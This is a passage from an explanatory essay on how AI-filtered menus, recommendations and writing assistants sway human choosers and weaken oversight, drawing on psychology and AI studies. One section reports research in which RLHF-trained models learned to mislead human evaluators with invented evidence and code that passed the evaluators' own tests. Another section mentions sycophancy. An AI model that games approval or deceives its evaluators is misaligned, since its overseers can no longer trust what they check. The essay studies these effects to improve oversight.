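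The effect has proved unreliable. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost exactly zero, with large differences between experiments. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) argued that those differences follow a pattern, with extra options doing more harm when they are hard to compare, when the task is difficult and when people don't already know what they want.

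Code and business plans are hard to compare, so overload may well occur there. But these results give little support for any particular number of options, such as three. Checking time is a better reason for a short menu. If each code fix takes ten minutes to check, six take an hour, and a programmer with half an hour will skip some even if the choice doesn't overwhelm them.

### Decoys

A decoy is an option that almost nobody picks but makes a similar option look better. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes the standard experiment. One group chooses between two candidates, a "target" and a "competitor", each better than the other in one respect. Another group chooses from the same two plus a decoy. In the classic version, the decoy is clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. If people ignored the decoy, as they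 logically could, the target's popularity relative to the competitor would be the same in both groups.

In the 2008 book *Predictably Irrational*, Dan Ariely describes offering 100 students a magazine subscription online for $59 or in print and online for $125. Of these students, 68 chose the cheaper subscription. He offered another 100 students the same two options plus print alone for $125. None of them chose print alone, but only 16 chose the $59 subscription.

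Such large effects are not typical. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that decoys worked when numbers described the options but mostly failed when people saw pictures or tried the products. Yang and Lynn (2014) tried to produce the effect 91 times and reported only 11 clear successes.

An AI system could create a decoy by accident. Generators often produce near-copies, so a menu may contain a good fix, a slightly worse version of it and a different fix. The worse version makes the good fix look better by comparison but doesn't do the same for the different fix. Showing test results as numbers, such as speed and pass rate, brings the menu closer to the conditions in which decoys work. Removing near-copies before display would solve this problem and make room for another option. The filter may be vulnerable too, because the hiring study found that decoys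 also sway language models acting as recruiters.

### The dispute over size

Researchers disagree about how strongly nudges work in general. Mertens and colleagues estimated an average effect of d = 0.43 (corrected from 0.45), based on 447 effects from 212 publications. An effect of that size would raise an option's share of choices from half to about two thirds. They also estimated that about 15% of nudges backfire.

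This average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the data with a method that averages over several models of how such bias arises. These were their estimates of d:

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise result per study |
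|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as feedback or simpler descriptions | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults or the range of options | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An effect of 0.04 would raise an option's share from 50% to about 52%. The third row is the most relevant to menus but also the least certain. Its corrected estimate of 0.12 has an interval from 0 to 0.43, so it is unclear from the data whether structural nudges work on average. The row also mixes defaults with other techniques. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, were similarly skeptical about nudges in general but made an exception for defaults.

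Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero averages depend on corrections that assume the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetric bell curve. About 91% of the observed effects are positive, so a curve centered near zero fits only if researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. The observed effects would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. Even under the critics' own models, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

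The point about symmetry seems right, but those two averages are less encouraging than they look. The positive half of any bell curve centered on zero has a positive average, so the figures mostly measure how much nudges vary. They would help only a designer who could tell in advance which nudges will work.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, went further, arguing that both the original average and the corrected one are meaningless because they combine such different things. In their *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues agreed that this variety is an important issue. A single paper can also shift an average a lot. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) had found an average effect of 8.7 percentage points in academic papers on nudging, compared with 1.4 points in trials by two large American "nudge units". In one of the academic papers, telling shoppers that organic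 and ordinary bananas cost the same seemed to raise the organic share from 25% to 76%. Data Colada pointed out that the researchers had not assigned shoppers to the comparison group at random, and that leaving out this paper lowers the academic average to 6.4 points.

More recent work mostly supports small average effects. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies, in which the corrected effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another synthesis of meta-analyses, whose abstract appears in New Economics Papers (2025), put the corrected average for behavior-change methods at 0.063, with a lot of unexplained variation. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for climate nudges.

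None of these averages predicts the effect of a particular menu well. A company with many users can measure that effect directly by randomizing the display while keeping the options the same. If people pick a certain fix 50% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes third, the display determines at least one pick in five, and those picks contribute little human judgement even though a person made them.

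### When the AI recommends a candidate

A system can also label some options as recommended. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how such labels affect hiring. The 528 participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. An earlier group had rated four of the applicants as about equally qualified. Two of these four were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified. Participants chose first without advice and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set the recommendations themselves, to favor one group or neither.

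Since participants had to choose three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant ended up with a majority from one group. The table gives the estimated share of shortlists on which most people were White:

| Whom the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One White and one non-White applicant | 49% | 54% |
| Both White applicants | 90% | 85% |
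| Both non-White applicants | 9% | 14% |

The researchers also tested a milder bias, based on how real language models had ranked similar résumés. For high-status jobs, this version favored White applicants about 74% of the time, and participants favored them 75% of the time.

This is an example of *automation bias*, the over-reliance on automated advice that overseers should remain aware of under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. But awareness may not be enough to prevent it, since participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45% less likely to favor White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White ones. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift some choices by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

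The study doesn't show that people will follow an AI system's advice when it means passing over a clearly better applicant. The four main applicants were about equally good, so following the advice didn't mean choosing someone worse. Participants chose the unqualified applicant in 15% of trials, while random selection would have included that applicant 60% of the time. The researchers excluded those 15% of trials. The participants were also ordinary people recruited online, working under time pressure, with no job at stake.

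Filters tend to produce close calls. When a system cuts 400 applications to five, the five will often look about equally good, so a small push from the display is enough to decide between them. No single choice from such a list would look unreasonable. The bias becomes visible only across many lists, which the individual recruiter may never see together.

Other experiments found similar effects on different tasks. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose personality traits for men and women after seeing an AI system's suggestions. Suggestions that fitted gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, and suggestions that went against stereotypes reversed the pattern. Adding a ChatGPT-written explanation of the suggestions made no real difference. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had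 worked with biased advice on a simulated medical diagnosis task using images kept making the same errors after the advice stopped.

People held on to their own views better in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They first judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the system disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Answering first may have made them harder to sway, though the task was also very different from hiring. A recruitment system could easily try the same order by letting the recruiter mark three favorites before any labels appear.

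### Suggested replies and questions

Suggested replies are among the most widely used AI menus. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) describe how Google built Smart Reply, which offered three short answers to an email. People soon used it for about 10% of the replies they sent from Google's Inbox mobile app. A neural network scored replies from a fixed set, and the software then picked three that differed in meaning. The network's scores were strongly biased toward positive replies, so the designers added a rule that put a negative reply in third place whenever the list would otherwise have positive replies but no negative one. Without this rule, someone invited to a meeting might have seen only ways to accept.

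Suggested replies can change the tone of a conversation as well as its speed. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) found that people who used them wrote faster and more positively, and that their partners felt closer to them, but people merely suspected of using them made a worse impression. A user who picks "Sounds great!" to save time may come across as more enthusiastic than they are.

Many chatbots also suggest the user's next question. Someone who asks about a medicine might see three follow-ups about the dose and none about alternative treatments. Choosing from three suggestions at each of five turns allows 243 different conversations, but the system proposed every question in them. In an experiment on self-introductions, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) gave 200 people a writing assistant that leaned towards work, personal interests or hospitality, and the results suggest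 that this affected which topics people chose to write about.

Suggestions can also change a writer's style. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their own cultures. The Indian participants wrote in a more Western style when they had AI suggestions, and the suggestions saved them less time than they saved the Americans.

### Writing assistants that take sides

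Autocomplete offers a writer one option at a time and replaces it every few seconds. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested what happens when the suggestions favor one side. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others used a GPT-3-based assistant with hidden instructions to argue either for or against social media.

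Participants whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and an assistant that opposed it had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, so most did not simply accept its suggestions. Those who finished quickly shifted more toward the assistant's view, but those who spent four to six minutes on the post still shifted.

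Their stated opinions moved too, though less than their writing did. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effects were d = 0.22 for the favorable assistant and d = 0.19 for the critical one. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

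For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions, and analyzed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writing suggestions often arrived before people had finished thinking of their own ideas. The writers then switched to judging whether they agreed with the suggestion, and built on it if they did. Seeing a suggestion on a topic made that topic more likely to appear in the essay, even after accounting for text that people had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

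Rejecting a suggestion still means reading it and thinking about it, and by then it has replaced whatever the person would have thought of next. This weakens the common defense that people can always ignore a filtered menu.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two follow-up experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools, some of them with an assistant that favored it. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that people who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted, even though they were probably more opposed to testing to begin with. Another group read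 the assistant's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so new information can't explain the whole effect.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, so it is stronger evidence that opinions changed. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting by people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those with an assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's did not move. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

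These studies measured opinions soon after the writing, so nobody knows how long the shift lasts. Much the same group of researchers ran all three studies, so replications by others would be valuable. The researchers also deliberately made the assistants one-sided, and an ordinary assistant would presumably have a weaker effect on any one person. But it may lean the same way for millions of people, so even a small shift could matter.

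### Warnings and written reasons

In the second experiment, telling participants that the assistant was biased, either before or straight after they wrote, did not reduce how much they shifted. Similarly, according to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, telling people about a nudge doesn't make them less susceptible to it, but they are more susceptible if they already wanted the option it favors. A notice that AI selected the options is therefore unlikely to protect the chooser much.

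Making people explain their decisions looks more promising. Tao and colleagues had students in a data science course write a short research proposal, for which GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed revision cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. In the main comparison of 129 students, those who only had to accept or reject each revision accepted 65% of the flawed ones, while those who also had to write down their reasons accepted 41%. The students who gave reasons accepted sound revisions at least as often as the others (86% compared with 81%), so they were more selective and not just less willing to accept revisions.

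These students still accepted two in five flawed revisions, and many of their written reasons were superficial. The requirement may have worked partly because it slowed them down, or because they expected an instructor to read their reasons. People who use a menu 50 times a day would probably soon write "looks good" every time. Asking for reasons seems best suited to rare and important choices, such as which invoice fix goes into the product or which five applicants get an interview.

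### Picking a prompt from an optimizer's list

Developers choose from a different kind of text menu when they pick a prompt, the written instructions that tell a model how to do a job. Software can now write and test these automatically. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, described early versions. A typical process has these steps:

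1. The developer supplies a set of example tasks and a way to score the answers.
2. A language model writes many candidate prompts.
3. The software tries each prompt on the tasks and records its average score.
4. The language model sees the best prompts so far, writes new ones based on them, and the software tests those too.
5. After many rounds, the developer reads the top few prompts and picks one, or the software simply returns the winner.

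The method often finds better prompts than people do. In tests by Yang and colleagues on school mathematics problems, the model PaLM 2 scored 71.8% with the well-known human-written prompt "Let's think step by step." It scored 80.2% with an optimized prompt that also told it to take a deep breath.

The score covers only what the example tasks measure. Suppose a company optimizes the prompt for a chatbot that answers questions about invoices, and the score is the share of conversations that end without a complaint. That score doesn't measure whether the answers were true, how the chatbot treats an angry customer if the examples contain none, or what it does when someone tries to get another customer's data. A prompt that makes the chatbot promise refunds could score very well.

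The top score is also partly luck. If 50 prompts each had a true success rate of 80%, and the software tested each on a separate random set of 100 tasks, the top score would be about 89%. Testing the finalists on new tasks would show how much of their scores was luck.

A developer who reads the prompts can catch some of these problems, such as an instruction to promise refunds, an answer copied from the example tasks, or a line that contradicts company policy. In this respect a prompt is much easier to oversee than a trained model, whose billions of numbers nobody can read.

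Reading a prompt is a poor way to predict how well it will work. Yang and colleagues found that with PaLM 2, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8%, "Let's solve the problem together" 60.5%, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" only 49.4%. A reader would have had little reason to expect such large differences, or that the third prompt would do worst. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but a prompt's side effects are also hard to predict from reading it. Telling a chatbot to "keep the customer happy" could make it slightly friendlier, or it could make it agree with customers who are wrong about what they owe.

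A developer who sees only the prompts and their scores will tend to take the top-scoring one, unless another is better written or the top one contains something obviously bad. A more useful menu would show what the chatbot says under each prompt, especially for questions where the prompts lead to different answers, because the developer can usually tell whether a customer should get a refund even if they don't know which wording works best.

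## What choosers fail to notice in pre-screened options

A person's final pick protects only against problems they notice. Shuffling the options and hiding the filter's ranking reduce the influence of the display, but don't help a chooser who overlooks a flaw or never thinks about what the filter removed. Psychologists and economists have studied these lapses mostly with faces, numbers and medical images. Newer experiments test people on text and code written by AI.

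### When the chosen option changes

Suppose a programmer picks the second invoice fix and the software applies the third by mistake. Experiments on *choice blindness* suggest that the programmer may well not notice, though most people would expect otherwise. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that the option presented as one's choice is not the one picked.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Those with unlimited time to choose noticed more, but still no more than 27%. Swaps between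 very different faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones.

Most participants then explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters judged these explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had.

Nothing depended on these choices, so people may have paid little attention. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used the same method on a task similar to the one annotators do to produce AI training data. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

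One of them had picked an answer that connected the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". But the written reasons as a whole make the 9% look less dramatic:

| What people wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not their choice | 9% |
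| Reasons that fitted the answer they had really picked | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer they were wrongly shown | 21% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people were apparently writing from memory and may not have reread the page. They clearly adopted the wrong answer as their own in only about a fifth. Nine people who had never objected described the swaps in a final questionnaire, so 40% of participants showed some awareness in total. The page showed only one answer, and a swap would be easier to spot if both were visible. But someone who suspects a swap and doesn't report it contributes no more to oversight than someone who notices nothing.

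Wu also simulated the effect of swapped labels on a reward model, using a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons instead of the participants' own picks. Randomly swapping 10% of the labels made a small reward model only 0.9 percentage points less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred, and swapping 30% made it 4.5 points less accurate. Developers usually check this accuracy, but it didn't reflect most of the damage. The gap between the model's scores for good and bad answers had halved by the time 16% of the labels were wrong, or 33% for a larger model. Swaps among the closest comparisons did much more harm than swaps among the clear ones, and people are probably least likely to notice a swap when the comparison is close.

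When half of the labels were wrong, they carried no information, and using the model to pick the best of 64 answers was no better than picking at random. The winning answer's proxy score still rose each time the number of candidates increased. Something similar happened with UltraFeedback, a widely used training dataset. Wu mentions a scoring bug that affected which answer counted as better in nearly half of its examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

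Having an AI judge choose may not solve the problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but some of these could do so only because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. When the user correctly described a model's choice but pressed it to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

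Software can easily prevent exact swaps by comparing the fix that enters the product, character by character, with the one the programmer picked. This doesn't work when the tool is supposed to change the chosen fix, for example by combining it with parts of another solution. The programmer then needs to see the changes and read them.

### What the filter left out

People also tend to forget options they never see. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested this with a simple filter. A computer drew six numbers between 50 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. After seeing one number, they guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A program then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, but withheld some or all of those on the other side. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

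In one round, people who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, and two more numbers stayed hidden. They could work out that both hidden numbers were below 100 and so averaged about 70, which gives an estimate of 110 for all six. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. Their median answer was 120. A comparison group saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, and its median answer was 110.

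Across all rounds, people made about half the error they would have made by ignoring the hidden numbers completely. This average combines two different groups. Among participants who followed a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them altogether.

Some participants first did six similar tasks and learned the right answer each time, but they still made the same mistake afterwards. When the arithmetic was harder, people neglected the numbers they couldn't see even more, although they spent longer on the task. A line on the screen reminding them of those numbers cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many of them could have made the correction but hadn't thought of it. Experiments on investment have found a similar error, in which people became too optimistic because they trusted past results without allowing for how those results had been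 selected.

None of these experiments used AI output, and a programmer usually knows much less about a filter than Enke's participants did. Forgetting the missing options also doesn't necessarily change which of three fixes the programmer thinks is best. It matters more for whether they trust any of the fixes.

In the earlier example, the tests pass 90% of correct fixes and 10% of wrong ones. About 22 of 64 attempts pass for the routine bug, most of them correct, while only about seven pass for the hard bug, most of them wrong. In both cases the programmer sees three fixes that passed every test. The number of failed attempts would distinguish the two cases, but a menu normally leaves it out.

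Adding "7 of 64 attempts passed" to the menu would cost almost nothing and would work much like Enke's reminder. Few programmers would know what to conclude from it, however. If the designers have measured how often the tests are wrong, they can do the calculation themselves:

share of attempts that are correct = (pass rate − 10%) ÷ 80%

A pass rate of 34% implies that 30% of the attempts were correct, while a pass rate of 11.6% implies that 2% were. In the second case, the interface could warn the programmer that most of the fixes passing the tests for this bug are probably wrong.

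Missing options can also make agreement among the remaining ones look more convincing than it is. A chooser who sees three fixes that take the same approach may think they confirm one another, but if the filter favors the largest group of similar solutions, it may have discarded fixes that took a different approach.

### Rare flaws

A good filter makes serious flaws rare, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes the original experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

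Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the effect holds for experts doing their normal work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with signs of cancer and 50 without into the workload of 14 radiologists. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 test cases in one session, so half the cases they saw showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

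The two settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the later session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less motivated. They say a cleaner comparison is impossible because radiologists would realize something was wrong if half of a clinic's mammograms suddenly showed cancer.

People could miss rare targets because they become less able to see them or because they want more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because smaller studies tended to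 report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. Professionals didn't reliably differ from novices, so expertise alone seems a poor defense.

A higher threshold for reporting a target often makes sense. If only one bag in 1,000 contains a knife, an ambiguous shape is probably something else. But a threshold that keeps the number of mistakes low can still be wrong when missing a target does far more harm than a false alarm.

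The mammogram results don't fit this explanation perfectly. If the radiologists had only raised their threshold, the standard model predicts that their false alarms would have fallen from 27% in the later session to about 10% in the clinic, but the actual rate was 20%. This is weak evidence, with only 50 cancer-free cases, but another cause, such as inattention, could also be involved. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on a comparison of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. Rarity doesn't always increase misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

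All these studies used images, so applying their findings to AI-written code or plans is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable, since a programmer who has accepted 200 good fixes in a row also has less reason to expect a bad one.

Suppose half of a model's unfiltered fixes are flawed and the programmer misses 7% of the flawed ones. Then 3.5% of all fixes are flawed ones that the programmer accepts. Now suppose a good filter cuts the share of flawed fixes to 1%, but the programmer misses 30% of those. Then 0.3% of the filtered fixes are flawed ones that the programmer accepts. The filter has made flaws 50 times rarer but undetected flaws only about 12 times rarer. It is clearly still worth having, but the programmer catches a smaller share of the flaws than the 93% that a test on half-flawed fixes would suggest. The true share is probably below even 70%, because the filter tends to remove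 the obvious flaws first.

Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. People choosing among AI outputs rarely get such prompt feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate the problem. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and count milder and milder cases as examples of a category that is becoming rare. A reviewer who no longer sees serious bugs might start to reject fixes over trivial matters of style.

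### Planting known flaws

Many obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer, filming them, and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. Having two people search the same image has helped in some studies but not in others.

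Becker and colleagues instead planted extra targets. In their first experiment, students looked for a T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained one. The researchers then mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment, people searched for either of two letters, and planted targets raised detection from 68% to 76%.

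Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags and, as soon as a screener spots one, tells them it was fictitious. A coding tool could likewise occasionally include a fix with a known bug among the options and reveal the bug as soon as the programmer chooses, as long as the tool could never apply that fix to the product. The planted bugs would also show roughly how many similar bugs the programmer misses.

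The benefit seems narrow. Students searching for both Ts and Os became no better at finding Os when the planted displays contained only Ts. The planted targets seemed to work by drawing attention to shapes like themselves. A company that plants calculation errors in invoice fixes therefore shouldn't expect its programmers to get better at spotting deleted customer records, and it can't plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

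Another remedy is to change the question. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that eliminated the effect by asking people which item looked *most* like the target, instead of whether a target was there. They point out that this would be useless at an airport, because every bag would yield a suspect item. That is much less of a problem when there are only three fixes to choose from. The programmer could say which one is most likely to contain a serious bug, and somebody could then examine that fix more closely.

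In a follow-up experiment, the same people first picked the most suspicious item and then decided whether it really was a target, and they again missed more of the rare targets. So it would probably be better to send the suspect fix to a second programmer or run extra tests on it than to ask the first programmer for a verdict.

### Wrong answers that convince

A filter that selects for people's approval can also make flaws harder to recognize, because the wrong answers that pass it tend to be convincing.

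*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score well on a reward model or some other stand-in for human judgment. The researchers applied it to two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. They then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct. For the reading questions, 35 people had three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code and write their own tests.

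After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The table shows how often people accepted an output that was in fact wrong:

| Task and training score | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, score learned from judgments of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, score learned from general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
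| Programming, score based on two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were consistent, and the evidence looked convincing even when the model had invented it. Its wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. People therefore relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The model's program for the same problem before training passed 58% of the full set, but it often failed the evaluator's first test.

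People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they still made more mistakes. Much more time would probably help, at least with the reading questions, since the correct answers to those came from people who had no time limit.

When Wen and colleagues trained the models to be correct instead of to win approval, their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed score was probably to blame rather than the training method itself. The score for programs was unusually easy to exploit because it depended only on passing the two simplest tests. The researchers chose it to imitate how their evaluators checked code, and it matched human verdicts nearly as well as one person's verdicts matched another's. The models were also small and are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

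The study didn't test best-of-n, but a filter that ranks candidates by predicted approval selects for the same thing. I expect a weaker effect, because choosing among 64 candidates changes a model's output less than long training does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a related problem from a set of experiments, in which chatbot replies selected for persuasiveness were less accurate.

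Wen and colleagues tested whether software could detect such answers from the model's internal activity. The method they used had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

### Help from a second AI

A second AI could also check each option and show the chooser what it found. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that if the AI's explanations are so persuasive that choosers always defer to them, the choosers add nothing.

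In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared different kinds of help for people judging whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. A separate AI checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Its verdicts were right for 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But for the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people.

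The researchers therefore focused on those 280 sentences. They gave nine groups of about 72 people different parts of the checker's output, and a tenth group no help. These were some of the results:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 64% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than with no help |
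| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

People who saw the reasoning and the verdict relied on the checker too much, which helped them when it was right but hurt them when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence level had a similar drawback, even though the confidence levels were fairly accurate and the interface warned that verdicts could be wrong. Only the quoted evidence helped people when the checker was right without hurting them when it was wrong. The evidence was also pre-screened, because the AI chose which passages to quote, but people could read the passages and draw their own conclusions.

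The case for showing people evidence is promising but not yet strong. Evidence was the only one of the nine kinds of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, so the result could be partly luck. Jain and colleagues also report 91.3% accuracy when the checker decided the cases it was confident about and people with evidence decided the rest, compared with 89.3% when people had no evidence. But the people with evidence worked later, and many had practiced on earlier rounds. In a final round, people without any help reached 90.3% with the same method, so practice may explain much of the gain.

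By that round, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. A tool that helps new reviewers may therefore need to show them less as they improve.

Sending people only the uncertain cases may also weaken the low-prevalence effect, though the study didn't test this. The checker was wrong on about 12% of all sentences but on nearly 40% of the uncertain ones, so people who see only those encounter mistakes more often. But nobody then checks the confident cases, and the reported figures imply that these contained more than half of the checker's mistakes (about 125 of roughly 236).

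Other kinds of AI help have had mixed results. According to Jain and colleagues' review of earlier work, CriticGPT, a model that criticizes other models' output, did better than individual people, but people using it did no better than the model alone. Debates between AI systems have helped only when the debaters had information that the person judging them lacked.

For the invoice fixes, these results suggest showing the programmer something to check instead of a verdict. A second AI could look for an invoice that a fix gets wrong and display it next to that fix, along with the date the fix produces. The programmer can run that case in seconds to see whether the date is right. If the AI finds no such invoice, the menu should show how many it tried, because the programmer could easily mistake an empty space next to a fix for proof that it works.

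## Choosing among trained models by their test results

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually picks from several versions it has trained. Nobody can read a model the way a programmer reads a code fix, so the people choosing depend almost entirely on test results.

### How a company picks a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses, then use reinforcement learning to make highly rated responses more likely. They often test many small changes to this recipe separately and combine them into one candidate. The candidate then goes through several kinds of checks:

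- automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality
- hands-on use by experienced staff, known informally as "vibe checks"
- safety tests, some of which can block a release
- A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company looks at their ratings, preferences and usage

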